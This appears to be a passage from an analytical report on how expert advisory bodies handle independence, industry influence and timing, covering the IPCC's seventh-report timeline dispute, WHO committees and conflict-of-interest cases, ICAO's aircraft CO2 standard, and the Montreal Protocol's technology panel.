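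US scientists found another way to take part, through observer organizations. In March 2025, ten universities and colleges that already had observer status formed an alliance hosted by AGU. By April they had nominated more than 280 authors, and AGU and the alliance later raised money for travel. Before that, scientists had faced the prospect of finding the money themselves, according to Inside Climate News' *Some US Scientists Stick with the IPCC*.

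The IPCC selected 55 authors who work in the United States, down from 74 for the sixth report, according to Eco-Business. Their share fell from about 10 to 8 percent. Inside Climate News counted 46 American researchers, probably because it used a different definition. Some of the decline might have happened anyway, because the IPCC was choosing more authors from developing countries. Pamela McElwee of Rutgers University, who helped coordinate the nominations, said she was not concerned about the drop because it had made room for others.

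Federal scientists were affected most. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a US government agency, had eight authors on the sixth report and has one on the seventh, who is listed as having retired in April 2025. The university route worked because most American climate scientists do not need their government's permission to take part, and their evidence is in journals that anyone can read. An expert panel whose members all worked for federal agencies, or for a few companies, could have lost nearly all its American members at once.

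### The deadlock over the seventh report

Governments that stayed in the IPCC have disrupted it more than the one that left. In August 2025, the IPCC expected to start publishing its three working group reports in mid-2028 and to publish the synthesis report by late 2029. But its members had not agreed on dates for the three reports, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) says they failed to agree for the sixth meeting in a row in Addis Ababa in October 2026.

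Governments disagree about whether all three reports should be published before the "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement, ends in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want to meet that deadline. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted it, arguing that more time would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of reviews and allow wider participation (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*).

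Al Gore, the former US vice-president, accused Saudi Arabia of trying to destroy the IPCC to keep accurate data on fossil fuels out of the stocktake. Harlan and Friedman noted in *Timing of Climate Science Reports Ignites a Hot Fight at U.N. Talks* (2026) that several of the countries seeking a delay are among the largest exporters or importers of fossil fuels. Fossil fuel interests may well explain the Saudi position, but they explain Kenya's poorly, and poorer countries do have fewer people to review thousands of pages.

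The October session reduced the choice to four timetables, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, listed:

| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

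The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even under the fastest options only the first report would be ready in time. The other two could still inform the political decisions at the end of that year.

The dispute spread to the budget because some countries objected that certain spending plans favoured a particular timetable. Without an agreed budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have spent even the money it already had on daily work or author meetings. Governments agreed on a partial budget at an online meeting at the start of December 2026. More than 30 African countries had warned that poor electricity and internet connections would make it hard to join. Fewer than ten managed to, according to a negotiator from Chad cited in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed session.

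The decision on dates will wait until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had said that governments needed to decide by the end of 2026 to have the reports out by the end of 2028. The authors have kept working. Expert review of the first Working Group II draft closed on 4 December, and review of the Working Group III draft runs until 2 February 2027, according to USAA-IPCC's *Engage*.

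Consensus gives every government a veto over the schedule and the budget, so a few members can delay the work of hundreds of scientists without disputing any of their findings. An organization could reduce this risk by fixing publication dates and several years of funding in its founding rules, before anyone knows what a report will contain.

### Questions the IPCC cannot answer

If the published studies of a problem are poor, the IPCC's authors can say so and express low confidence, but they cannot run an experiment or send someone to take a better measurement.

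IPCC authors also cannot use evidence that a company will show only in confidence. The panel's procedures allow unpublished material only if the authors can justify including it and reviewers can see it on request. This is a good rule for a public assessment, and it might have prevented the glacier error if the authors had followed its spirit. Climate scientists can accept this limit because most of the evidence they need is public. The UN's new scientific panel on AI, which people often compare with the IPCC, covers a field in which companies hold much of the important evidence.

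The other limit is speed. The first expert review must normally last at least six weeks, the joint review by governments and experts at least eight, and the government review of the summary another eight, though governments can vote to shorten them. These reviews normally total at least 22 weeks, not counting the time needed to choose authors, write three drafts and hold an approval session. Even the special report on 1.5°C, which governments requested with some urgency in December 2015, did not appear until October 2018.

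## Expert committees at the World Health Organization

The WHO often has to advise health ministries within months, or within days in an emergency. The IPCC's method is too slow for this, so the WHO convenes small groups of outside specialists, usually for a few days. Much of the evidence these groups need comes from drug and pesticide makers, which also employ or fund many of the people who understand it.

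### From the roster to the recommendation

WHO's *Regulations for Expert Advisory Panels and Committees* distinguish a panel, a standing roster of experts on a subject, from a committee, whose members the Director-General chooses from that roster for a particular meeting. The Director-General appoints people to the roster for renewable terms of up to four years, after consulting their national authorities. They receive travel expenses and a daily allowance but no pay.

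The Director-General prepares the draft agenda for a meeting and decides how many experts to invite, though the regulations call for a balance of regions, sexes, disciplines and schools of thought. The WHO secretariat therefore has much more control than the IPCC secretariat, because at the IPCC elected scientists choose the authors and governments agree on the outline. This makes it harder for a government to place a loyal expert on a WHO committee, but easier for WHO staff to invite people who already agree with them.

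Committee members may not take instructions from any government. They normally meet in private and do not vote on scientific questions. Members who dissent can have their opinions and reasons included in the report. The committee must approve the report before the meeting ends, which leaves little time for each decision. In May 2025 the committee on essential medicines considered 59 applications in five days, according to WHO's *The selection and use of essential medicines* (2026). At that pace, members must rely heavily on whoever prepared the files.

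A committee's conclusions do not bind the WHO. The Director-General cannot rewrite the report, but can tell the chair that a statement might harm the interests of the organization or a member state. The chair may then delete the statement without consulting the other members. This is a poor rule, because it lets two people quietly remove a finding the whole committee agreed on.

The Director-General's freedom matters most in emergencies. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty on outbreaks, an emergency committee advises whether to declare an international emergency, but the Director-General decides. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one over mpox even though more committee members opposed the declaration than supported it, which made it clear that he was responsible for the decision.

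### Declarations of interests

An expert must declare relevant interests before the WHO sends a formal invitation. According to WHO guidelines, the declaration covers income, investments, research money and patents from the previous four years, including those of a spouse or children. The WHO calls a shareholding in one company "significant" if it is worth more than $5,000, and consulting fees "significant" if they exceed that amount in a year. It also asks about any work for the tobacco industry.

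If an interest could affect an expert's judgement, the WHO can let the expert take part fully and disclose the interest, exclude them from part of the work, or exclude them altogether. For example, a doctor who once received a small speaking fee would probably take part in full, while a scientist who ran a company's trial might present the results and leave before the group decided what to recommend.

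The department that organizes the meeting normally assesses the experts' declarations of interest, and consults the WHO's ethics office when in doubt. It must weigh a declared interest against several factors, including whether other suitable experts are available. This is realistic, but it makes the rules weakest in fields with few experts. A department that has spent months trying to recruit a specialist also has a reason to judge the conflict manageable.

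The forms are confidential, but the WHO must publish a summary of any interest that leads it to restrict an expert's participation or attach conditions to it. It also publishes the names and short biographies of proposed members at least two weeks before a new group first meets, so that outsiders can report undeclared ties. The chair should have no conflict at all, and most members should have none. These rules also apply to people who are not covered by the ban on secondments from private companies, such as a professor with a consulting contract.

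### Expert opinion without systematic reviews

An expert with no financial ties can still be wrong, for example by remembering the studies that support a favourite treatment and forgetting the rest. A systematic review reduces this risk by searching for all the relevant studies and judging their quality by a stated method. In 2003 the WHO's leadership approved internal "guidelines for guidelines" that called for such reviews.

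Oxman, Lavis and Fretheim (2007) examined departments' practice in *The use of evidence in WHO recommendations*, published in the Lancet. They analysed interviews with 21 people in 16 departments that together issued nearly 180 sets of recommendations a year. Almost all the departments convened experts, but only a few directors mentioned commissioning systematic reviews, and only one reported grading the quality of the evidence. None had used the new internal guidelines.

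One director complained that expert meetings tended to produce either the lowest common denominator or the views of a "strong" person at the table. Another, asked about possible harms, replied, "No harms are likely, since the recommendations were made by the top experts." The researchers also read four clinical guidelines, on HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and childhood illness, and found that none explicitly linked its recommendations to evidence, although these were the areas where good trial evidence was most likely to exist.

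The interviews took place between September 2003 and February 2004, soon after the new rules were introduced, so departments had little time to adopt them. But an unpublished internal review had found similar weaknesses, and nobody at the WHO was enforcing the rules. Imaging Technology News (2007) reported that Richard Horton, the Lancet's editor, called the study "a pretty seismic event".

### The Guidelines Review Committee

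The WHO responded in 2007 by creating a Guidelines Review Committee of staff and outside members. According to *Common issues raised during the quality assurance process of WHO guidelines*, the committee examines each guideline twice. At the proposal stage it checks the scope, the methods and the composition of the expert group, and before publication it checks whether the group followed the required steps.

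The WHO also adopted GRADE, a method that separates the quality of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation. An expert group rates its confidence in a treatment's effects as high, moderate, low or very low. It considers this rating along with harms, costs, fairness and what patients value, then makes a strong or conditional recommendation.

Sinclair, Isba and colleagues (2013), in *World Health Organization Guideline Development*, compared ten guidelines that the committee had approved with ten older ones from the same departments. The average score for rigour rose from 31 to 68 percent. The score for editorial independence, which covers how a guideline reports and handles funding and conflicts of interest, rose from 21 to 74 percent. The newer guideline was substantially better in seven of the ten pairs and only a little better, or worse, in the other three.

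The assessors knew which guidelines were new, and the scores do not measure whether the recommendations were right. Still, the changes were large and easy to see, such as a full methods section where there had been almost none. Three documents that had not gone through the committee scored about as badly as the old guidelines, which suggests that the committee's review made a difference. Some departments avoided review by labelling a guideline a "policy brief" or a "meeting report", and one director called the process a "monstrous bureaucracy".

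Disclosure also became common. In *Declarations and conflicts of interest in WHO guidelines*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2017), one of whom worked for the WHO, found that 89 percent of 176 approved guidelines reported on outside contributors' declarations of interest. Of the 57 that reported a conflict, 45 explained how the WHO had dealt with it, most often by excluding the person from deliberations or from drafting recommendations. No guideline reported commercial funding, but 27 percent did not disclose their funding source.

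WHO guidelines improved less in how they used evidence than in how they reported it. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) examined guidelines from 2007 to 2012 that used GRADE, a system for rating evidence and recommendations. Of their 289 strong recommendations, 160 rested on evidence that warranted low or very low confidence. GRADE allows this in a few situations, such as when a treatment may prevent death and is unlikely to do much harm. But according to *Going into the black box* (Ingold, Gomez and colleagues, 2024), 84 percent of the 160 did not fit these exceptions.

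Ingold and colleagues observed 16 meetings during the 2019 update of the WHO's guideline on HIV testing and interviewed 13 participants. Some said the WHO can be reluctant to make conditional recommendations because countries may not adopt them and donors may not pay for them. This gives expert groups a practical reason to sound more certain than they are. The evidence reviews also focused on whether a type of testing worked and included little about cost or feasibility, so members filled the gaps with their own judgement.

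Ingold and colleagues found no formal, transparent process for choosing guideline group members. One WHO employee had heard colleagues in other guideline groups say they would not invite someone "very difficult". Donors attended the main meeting as observers and could talk to members during breaks, though the researchers saw no attempt to influence anyone. The lead researcher was a WHO employee, which gave her unusual access but may have made some people less frank. The WHO has become much better at documenting how experts reach a recommendation, but has done less to prevent staff from choosing experts who will agree with them.

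### The tobacco inquiry of 2000

In the 1990s, lawsuits in the United States forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents. Gro Harlem Brundtland, then the WHO's Director-General, asked a committee under Thomas Zeltner, a Swiss health official, to search them for evidence of attempts to influence the organization. In 2000 the committee reported that the companies had worked for years to subvert the WHO's efforts to control smoking.

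Tobacco companies had tried to get the WHO's tobacco budget cut, set other UN agencies against the WHO, and used apparently independent scientists and institutes to attack its work. They also hired a former WHO scientist to write in support of their position on pesticides used on tobacco. When the WHO's cancer agency studied passive smoking, Philip Morris planned to spend $2 million in one year to counter the results. The study probably cost no more than $3 million over ten years.

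The companies replied that they had only argued their case, as any industry may, and that the documents described the past. The first point has some merit, but it does not excuse hiding who was paying. The documents are much stronger evidence of the companies' intentions than of the campaign's effects. The committee believed that the campaign had slowed tobacco control, but could not measure by how much.

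In 2001 the World Health Assembly, in which all member states vote, urged governments to watch for tobacco industry ties in their own delegations. The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, requires its parties to protect health policy from the industry's interests. The WHO now refuses to engage with tobacco companies. This is easier to justify for tobacco than for medicines, because the WHO does not need cigarette makers' help to reduce smoking. Declarations of interests would not have exposed most of the industry's campaign to influence the WHO, since it depended on people who concealed their ties. The campaign became public only because courts made the companies open their files.

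### Advisers' industry ties in the 2009 influenza pandemic

On 11 June 2009 the WHO declared an influenza pandemic. Governments spent billions of dollars on vaccines and antiviral drugs, but the disease proved milder than many had feared. A year later, *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), an investigation for the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, reported that people with industry ties had helped write the WHO's advice.

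The investigation's central example was WHO guidance from 2004 that told countries considering antivirals to stockpile them. Its author, Fred Hayden, confirmed that Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consulting at the time. He said that participants in the 2002 meeting that led to the guidance had filled in declarations of interest, but the WHO had not published them. The WHO also kept secret the names of the emergency committee's members, who advised it on declaring the pandemic. On the day the investigation appeared, a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly also criticized the WHO.

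The WHO replied that it had safeguards against conflicts of interest, and Margaret Chan, its Director-General, dismissed the allegations as "conspiracies". Medical Xpress (2010) noted that the BMJ had named three of the 22 scientists who worked on the guidelines and had offered no direct evidence that payments changed the advice. After the WHO published the emergency committee's names and interests, one member told the trade publication Scrip that the committee had not discussed individual products (*WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma*). That answer is incomplete because declaring a pandemic could raise demand for all flu vaccines and antivirals.

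A committee under Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, then reviewed the WHO's response. According to the WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the committee had full access to internal documents. It heard from vaccine makers and from critics, including the BMJ's editor, in sessions open to the media. It found no evidence of malfeasance and attributed the WHO's decisions partly to the public health habit of erring on the side of safety. But it criticized the secrecy over the emergency committee and found that the WHO's procedures for handling advisers' conflicts of interest were not robust or open enough.

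The review was not wholly independent. Chan had proposed it, and its original members included John Mackenzie, who had chaired the emergency committee and later had to resign from the review. Its members could read the WHO's files but could not force companies to open theirs, as American courts had forced tobacco companies to do. The review's finding therefore suggests that a corrupt decision inside the WHO was unlikely, but it is weaker evidence on whether years of paid lectures and joint research had made experts too favourable to antivirals.

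The World Health Assembly commended the review and urged countries to support its 15 recommendations. The WHO now publishes the names of emergency committee members. The case for Tamiflu also weakened. Hayden had been a main author of a Roche-sponsored study claiming that the drug cut hospital admissions by 60 percent. In 2014, after Roche released its full trial reports, the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that produces systematic reviews, found that the drug shortened symptoms by less than a day, with no good evidence that it reduced admissions. The WHO downgraded the drug on its list of essential medicines in 2017. Access to the full trial data in 2004 might have improved the guidance more than stricter rules on fees would have.

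### The opioid guidelines withdrawn in 2019

In a May 2019 report, two members of the US Congress, Katherine Clark and Hal Rogers, accused Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, of influencing two WHO documents. One, from 2011, advised governments on making controlled medicines available, and the other, from 2012, covered persistent pain in children. Clark and Rogers said that people and organizations with financial ties to Purdue had helped shape the advice. They objected to a claim that fewer than 1 percent of patients become dependent on opioids, and to advice that set no maximum dose for children.

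Purdue denied the allegations. Palliative care specialists argued that the report confused ordinary professional contacts with corruption, and that fear of opioids already left many dying people in agony. There is also a medical reason not to set a maximum dose, since doctors treating severe pain raise the dose until it works or the side effects become too serious. Poor access to opioids was a real problem. A Lancet commission had estimated in 2017 that low-income countries received only 0.1 of the roughly 300 tonnes of medical opioids distributed worldwide each year.

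The WHO withdrew both documents within weeks. It cited new scientific evidence and said the decision would also address the concerns about conflicts of interest. In December 2020 it issued a new guideline on chronic pain in children. The guideline recommended morphine only for children who were dying or had life-limiting conditions, and called for trained staff to manage the treatment.

The WHO wrote the 2012 guideline under its reformed procedures, so review by the Guidelines Review Committee was not enough to prevent this dispute. Declarations of interest work best for direct payments to individuals, and less well when a company funds professional societies and patient groups whose members sincerely share its view. Withdrawing the guideline was a crude remedy because it left countries without WHO guidance on children's pain for about 18 months. The WHO could first have warned readers about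 the disputed passages and asked a new group to review them.

### Two panels on glyphosate

Glyphosate is the active ingredient of the weedkiller Roundup. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO's cancer agency, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016 the Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), which the WHO runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk through the diet. The two panels differed in at least three ways.

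| | IARC, 2015 | JMPR, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can glyphosate cause cancer under some circumstances? | Is it likely to cause cancer at the levels people eat? |
| Evidence | Published studies and public government documents | Published studies and unpublished company studies |
| Members | Scientists without relevant conflicts; conflicted specialists could contribute but not decide | Scientists acting in a personal capacity, after the WHO assessed their declarations |

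IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether something can cause cancer at all, while JMPR assesses risk, which also depends on the dose. IARC's categories describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger, so processed meat is in the same top category as tobacco smoke although smoking kills far more people. The two verdicts on glyphosate can both be true because a chemical might harm farm workers who spray it for years but not people who eat traces of it in bread.

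The different questions explain only part of the dispute. The European Food Safety Authority also assessed glyphosate as a hazard and concluded in November 2015 that it was unlikely to cause cancer in humans. So scientists also disagreed about which studies to trust and how to interpret tumours in rats and mice. IARC judged the evidence of cancer sufficient in animals but limited in humans. JMPR found no cancer risk in rodents at doses relevant to people, though it could not rule out cancer in mice at very high doses.

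IARC's rule on evidence lets any outside scientist check its work, but it can exclude useful data. Its panel set aside several company studies on animals because the summaries it had lacked enough detail. JMPR could examine fuller reports, including long and expensive experiments that universities would not normally fund, but outsiders could not easily repeat its assessment. Publication also does not guarantee independence. In 2025 a journal retracted an influential 2000 review that had found glyphosate safe, because of evidence that employees of Monsanto, the maker of Roundup, had secretly helped write it.

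Critics of IARC also point to a large American study of farmers and other pesticide users. The chair of the IARC panel knew that the study's unpublished data showed no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer of most concern, but IARC's rules barred the panel from using unpublished data. The study appeared in a journal in 2017 and found no overall link among more than 54,000 people. The rule is sensible, but it meant that IARC reached its verdict without some of the best evidence on humans.

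Another criticism concerns an American statistician who advised the panel as an invited specialist, without a vote. He worked part-time for an environmental campaign group, and soon after the meeting became a paid consultant to lawyers suing over glyphosate. The WHO's rules on declarations do not cover interests that arise later, so they would not have required him to declare the consulting work. A short ban on related paid work after a meeting would help close this gap.

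JMPR's critics focused on its chair, Alan Boobis, and co-chair, Angelo Moretto, who both had roles at the International Life Sciences Institute, a largely industry-funded research organization. The Guardian reported that the institute had received $500,000 from Monsanto and $528,500 from a pesticide trade association in 2012. Boobis replied that his position there was unpaid. That removes the concern about personal income, but under the WHO's guidelines a leading role in an organization is also a possible conflict of interest, and a chair should be free of even a perceived one. The panel should probably have had a different chair, even though other regulators reached similar conclusions about glyphosate.

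Neither panel had an ideal rule on company data. An organization could instead accept company studies on condition that it may publish everything in them except genuine trade secrets. The EU's General Court moved in this direction in 2019, when it ordered the food safety authority to release glyphosate studies it had withheld. If companies object that competitors could use their data, a regulator can bar competitors from using it to get their own products approved.

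### Aspartame in 2023

A similar split occurred over the sweetener aspartame. In July 2023 IARC called it "possibly carcinogenic", a weaker category than glyphosate's, because there was limited evidence that it causes liver cancer. A joint FAO/WHO committee on food additives reviewed it at about the same time and kept the acceptable daily intake at up to 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. If a can of diet drink contains 200 to 300 milligrams, a person weighing 70 kilograms could drink 9 to 14 cans a day within that limit, assuming they consumed no other aspartame.

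The two panels coordinated their work on aspartame and announced their results together, whereas the verdicts on glyphosate had come 14 months apart. The joint announcement let the WHO explain the difference between hazard and risk immediately. But Reuters had reported IARC's planned classification about two weeks earlier, so many people heard that aspartame might cause cancer before they heard how much was safe to consume.

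## Panels that seat the regulated industry: aviation and the ozone treaty

The WHO tries to keep company employees away from its experts' final judgements. ICAO and the ozone treaty instead gave them seats on their panels, because manufacturers knew best what their engineers could build. ICAO's committee produced an aircraft emissions limit that required almost nothing of manufacturers, while the ozone panel helped governments phase out whole families of chemicals.

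### From a proposal to an ICAO standard

ICAO has more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, on matters from pilots' licences to flight recorders. A state must follow a standard or tell ICAO how its own rules differ, while a recommended practice is only advice. ICAO puts the usual time from proposal to adoption at about two years. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz describe most of the steps in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies on possible models for governing AI:

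1. The Council, a governing body of 36 states, refers a problem to the Air Navigation Commission. The idea may come from the Assembly, in which all member states sit.
2. One of the Commission's 17 technical panels studies the problem and drafts a text. States and international organizations, including industry associations, nominate the panel's members.
3. The Commission reviews the draft. ICAO then writes to states and organizations for comments, which the Commission considers in a final review, according to IFATCA's *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*, a page by the air traffic controllers' federation.
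4. The Council adopts the standard if two thirds of its members agree.
5. States have three months to object. Unless a majority does so, the standard takes effect. A state that will not fully comply can file a "difference".

Filing a difference can be costly, because other states may respond by withholding approvals from that state's airlines.

States nominate the Air Navigation Commission's 19 members, and the Council appoints them for three years. Most members are nominated by one state each, but eight European countries jointly nominated one. According to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*, members act independently and do not represent whoever nominated them. But the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, requires each state to pay its own nominees on ICAO's commissions and committees. Commissioners also need a new nomination to serve a second term.

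Panel members are also supposed to give their own expert opinion, though the state or association that sent them pays their expenses. But CANSO (2020), an association representing air traffic control providers, tells its members that taking part in panels lets them "represent the views of the industry".

Industry involvement probably does little harm in safety work. Airlines and aircraft makers lose money and customers when aircraft crash, so they mostly want what passengers want. Heffernan and Schwartz count safety as ICAO's greatest success, citing examples such as the standards for the system that warns pilots of a possible collision. Emissions limits are a harder test of industry involvement, since manufacturers would bear much of the cost and people who may never fly would get much of the benefit.

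### The committee that wrote the carbon dioxide standard

Environmental standards go through a separate body, the Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection, which advises the Council directly. In early 2016 it had 24 member states, eight of them in the European Union, plus observers from industry and a few from environmental groups. By 2025 it had 33 member states and 22 observers, and members and observers had nominated more than 1,200 experts to its working groups, according to ICAO (2025). Observers take part in the technical work but not in the final decision.

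ICAO agreed in 2009 to develop a carbon dioxide standard for aircraft. Two years later the committee decided that its purpose was to cut emissions beyond what would happen without it, according to Transport & Environment, a European campaign group. The committee then needed a fair way to compare a business jet with an airliner. It chose this measure:

(1/SAR)avg ÷ RGF^0.24

SAR, or specific air range, is the distance an aircraft flies in cruise per unit of fuel, so 1/SAR is the fuel it burns per kilometre. RGF measures cabin floor area. An aircraft with twice the floor area of another gets the same score if it burns about 18 percent more fuel per kilometre, because 2^0.24 is about 1.18. The permitted score rises with the aircraft's maximum take-off weight.

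The committee's own working groups modelled the possible limits. ICAO's *Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2026) is the fullest public account of how they do this. It covers a later revision but follows methods from the earlier round. The groups first collect a score for every relevant aircraft. They then ask each manufacturer whether it could modify each of its aircraft to meet each possible limit. Finally, models simulate which aircraft airlines would buy over the coming decades and estimate the fuel, emissions and costs. American and European aviation agencies manage the two main models of the future fleet.

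Governments therefore ran the models, but manufacturers supplied most of the inputs. In the later round, 137 aircraft needed a score for carbon dioxide. Manufacturers provided 115 of the scores, or 84 percent. Another 20 came from Piano, a commercial program that estimates aircraft performance independently, but the groups used its figures only with the manufacturers' approval. The remaining two came from a public database of certified aircraft.

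The manufacturers also supplied all the answers about what they could improve. These answers matter a great deal because the models treat an aircraft that cannot meet a limit as unavailable to airlines. In one set of results, fuel use and costs changed sharply between two neighbouring options, largely because of how the models replaced the excluded aircraft. A manufacturer that was pessimistic about its own designs could change the apparent cost of a strict limit, and nobody else in the process had the information to correct its answers.

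### How strict the 2016 limit was

The committee agreed on the standard in February 2016, and the Council adopted it in March 2017. It applied to new designs from 2020 and, from 2023, to designs already in production. Aircraft that still fail it in 2028 must go out of production unless the manufacturer modifies them, according to International Airport Review's *ICAO Council adopts new CO2 emissions standard for aircraft* (2017).

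ICSA, a coalition of environmental groups with an observer's seat on the committee, sets out the critics' case in *ICAO's CO2 Standard for New Aircraft*. Its main objection is to the committee's 2013 decision to consider only technology that would be complete and flight-tested by 2016. New designs take years to reach the market, and each generation already burns at least 10 percent less fuel than the last, so ICSA concluded that every new type certified after 2020 would meet the limit anyway.

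The rule for existing designs was looser still. It would not fully apply until 2028, yet the Airbus A320neo and Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2016 and 2017, already beat it by at least one step on the committee's scale. ICSA suspected that the delay protected a few old production lines and that the committee had skewed its assumptions in the manufacturers' favour. ICSA also objected to the metric because it gives no direct credit for making an aircraft lighter so that it can carry more.

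The first estimates of the standard's effect varied widely. The White House, which had pushed for a strong standard, expected it to save 650 million tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2020 and 2040, while Transport & Environment expected about 300 million. The director of the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, said in Eco-Business' *UN group agrees to aircraft standards to cut CO2 emissions* that the standard required cuts of 4 percent over 12 years, when market forces alone would deliver more than 10 percent. ICCT (2018) reported that the average newly delivered airliner already complied.

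The US Environmental Protection Agency eventually agreed with the pessimists. When it adopted limits matching ICAO's at the end of 2020, its technical analysis predicted "no costs and no emission reductions", as quoted in Mondaq's *EPA Implements Clean Air Act Authority to Finalize Greenhouse Gas Emission Standards*. The Trump administration had a political reason to emphasize that the rule cost nothing, but 11 states that wanted a much stricter rule also expected no reductions, according to Hart Energy's *US EPA Finalizing First-ever Airplane Emissions Rules*. Since both sides expected no reductions, that prediction is probably about right. A US court upheld the American rule in 2023 because the agency was allowed to match ICAO, so the ruling is not evidence that ICAO's limit was any good.

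The standard has had some marginal effect. The 2028 cut-off threatened Boeing's 767 freighter, a 1980s design, until the US Congress gave it a five-year exemption in 2024. The standard also prevents manufacturers from introducing much less efficient versions of existing aircraft, as ICSA acknowledged. These effects fall far short of the purpose the committee stated in 2011.

### Closed documents and Airbus's red lines

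Members and observers must sign an agreement before they can read the committee's papers on a secure website. ICAO has warned that a breach could lead to suspension. In January 2016 it refused to let a delegation from the European Parliament observe the decisive meeting. According to ICSA (2019), no civil society observer had ever been invited to the Council, where the political decisions take place. The report of the 2016 meeting cost $452, according to Climate Home News' *Aviation’s black box*.

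The European Commission sent Airbus the draft European position before the deadline of 7 December 2015, and Airbus suggested changes, according to Transport & Environment's *How Airbus was allowed to write its own climate rules*, which draws on emails the group obtained after an 18-month appeal. Environmental groups did not get to see the draft. On 4 December, Airbus received the proposed limits and dates and replied three minutes later, "Yes, we can live with this." On the first day of the February meeting, Airbus asked the Commission to confirm that Europe would respect its "red lines".

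The emails are good evidence of privileged access but weaker evidence that Airbus changed the result, because the Commission's reply about the red lines is blacked out and nobody knows what Europe would have proposed otherwise. The Commission said that it consults governments, industry and campaigners, and that contact with Europe's largest aircraft maker is normal. All observers, including industry's, had to leave the room for the final decision, but manufacturers had already supplied the data behind every option being considered.

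A Dutch member of the European Parliament asked the Commission for seven papers setting out "European views". The European Ombudsman's *Besluit in zaak 236/2019/TE* found that the Commission could lawfully refuse, because non-EU countries had helped write the papers and some of those countries objected to their release. But the Ombudsman did not accept that objections from EU governments would have justified a refusal, and expected the Commission to press ICAO for more openness.

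More recent complaints concern who attends. The Irish Examiner's *Industry has executed a ‘corporate capture’ of UN aviation body* reports that the think tank InfluenceMap counted 14 industry delegates for every climate expert at a 2025 meeting of the committee. Headcounts are a poor measure of influence when observers have no final say. More troublingly, InfluenceMap also counted more than 20 state representatives who worked for aviation or fossil fuel companies. ICAO replied, in Eco-Business' *UN aviation body pushes back on transparency, influence concerns on sustainability talks*, that states do not tell it whether their delegates also work for companies. Requiring declarations of interests, as the WHO does, would at least give ICAO that information.

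### Whether anyone else had the data

The best defence of ICAO's arrangement is that regulators could not have done the work alone. Only a manufacturer knows exactly how much fuel its aircraft burns and what its engineers could improve, and it will not show rivals those figures without a promise of secrecy. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it might stop receiving sensitive industry information if it published what it had.

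Outsiders can make decent estimates for aircraft already flying, as the use of Piano shows. Manufacturers have a much larger advantage on future designs, but not a total one. In 2010 independent experts convened by ICAO judged that regulatory pressure could reduce fuel use per tonne carried by 1.48 to 1.74 percent a year, compared with about 1 percent in practice. The committee had this advice but did not base the standard on it.

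The claim that manufacturers would stop sharing data also seems too pessimistic. They cannot sell an aircraft until an aviation authority certifies it, so governments could make the data a condition of certification. ICAO could also protect trade secrets without closing the whole discussion, as Transport & Environment's *ICAO decides CO2 standard* argued. For example, charts in ICAO's 2026 assessment plot every aircraft's margin without naming the aircraft.

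### The revision of 2026

On 27 March 2026 the Council made the limit for new designs 10 percent stricter from 2031, according to ICAO's *New aircraft will face stricter environmental standards*. The working groups had modelled limits for large aircraft that were 3 to 17 percent stricter, including the 17 percent option mainly to test the boundary. They improved on the earlier round by considering technology that manufacturers expected to prove by 2029, rather than only what was already about to fly.

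But a cut of 10 percent between 2020 and 2031 is just under 1 percent a year, about the industry's normal rate of progress. If the limit had followed the independent experts' estimates from 2010, it would have fallen by roughly 15 to 18 percent. The comparison is rough, because the experts measured fuel per tonne carried and the standard does not.

The new rule for aircraft already in production is weaker. It applies from 2035, but the groups again considered only technology proven by 2029. For aircraft of 70 to 115 tonnes, which include most A320neos and 737 MAXs, the 2035 limit will be the one ICAO agreed for new designs in 2016.

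### The ozone treaty's technology panel

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, insulating foam and spray cans, and to clean circuit boards. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. It also required governments to review the limits at least every four years, with advice from expert panels.

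One of these became the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. It has about 20 members and works through technical committees, each covering particular uses, such as refrigeration or fire suppression. The treaty's member governments appoint the panel and the committees' co-chairs. The co-chairs choose the other committee members, usually from government nominees. Members are unpaid. Employers or governments generally cover the costs of those from rich countries, and a treaty fund pays for others to travel. Throughout the panel's history, many members have worked for companies that make or use the chemicals.

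In 1989 the technology experts' first report concluded that cutting CFCs by at least 95 percent by 2000 was technically feasible. The next year governments agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996, with exceptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Developed countries largely met that deadline. The panel's industry members do not appear to have protected the CFC business, although their estimate turned out to be too cautious.

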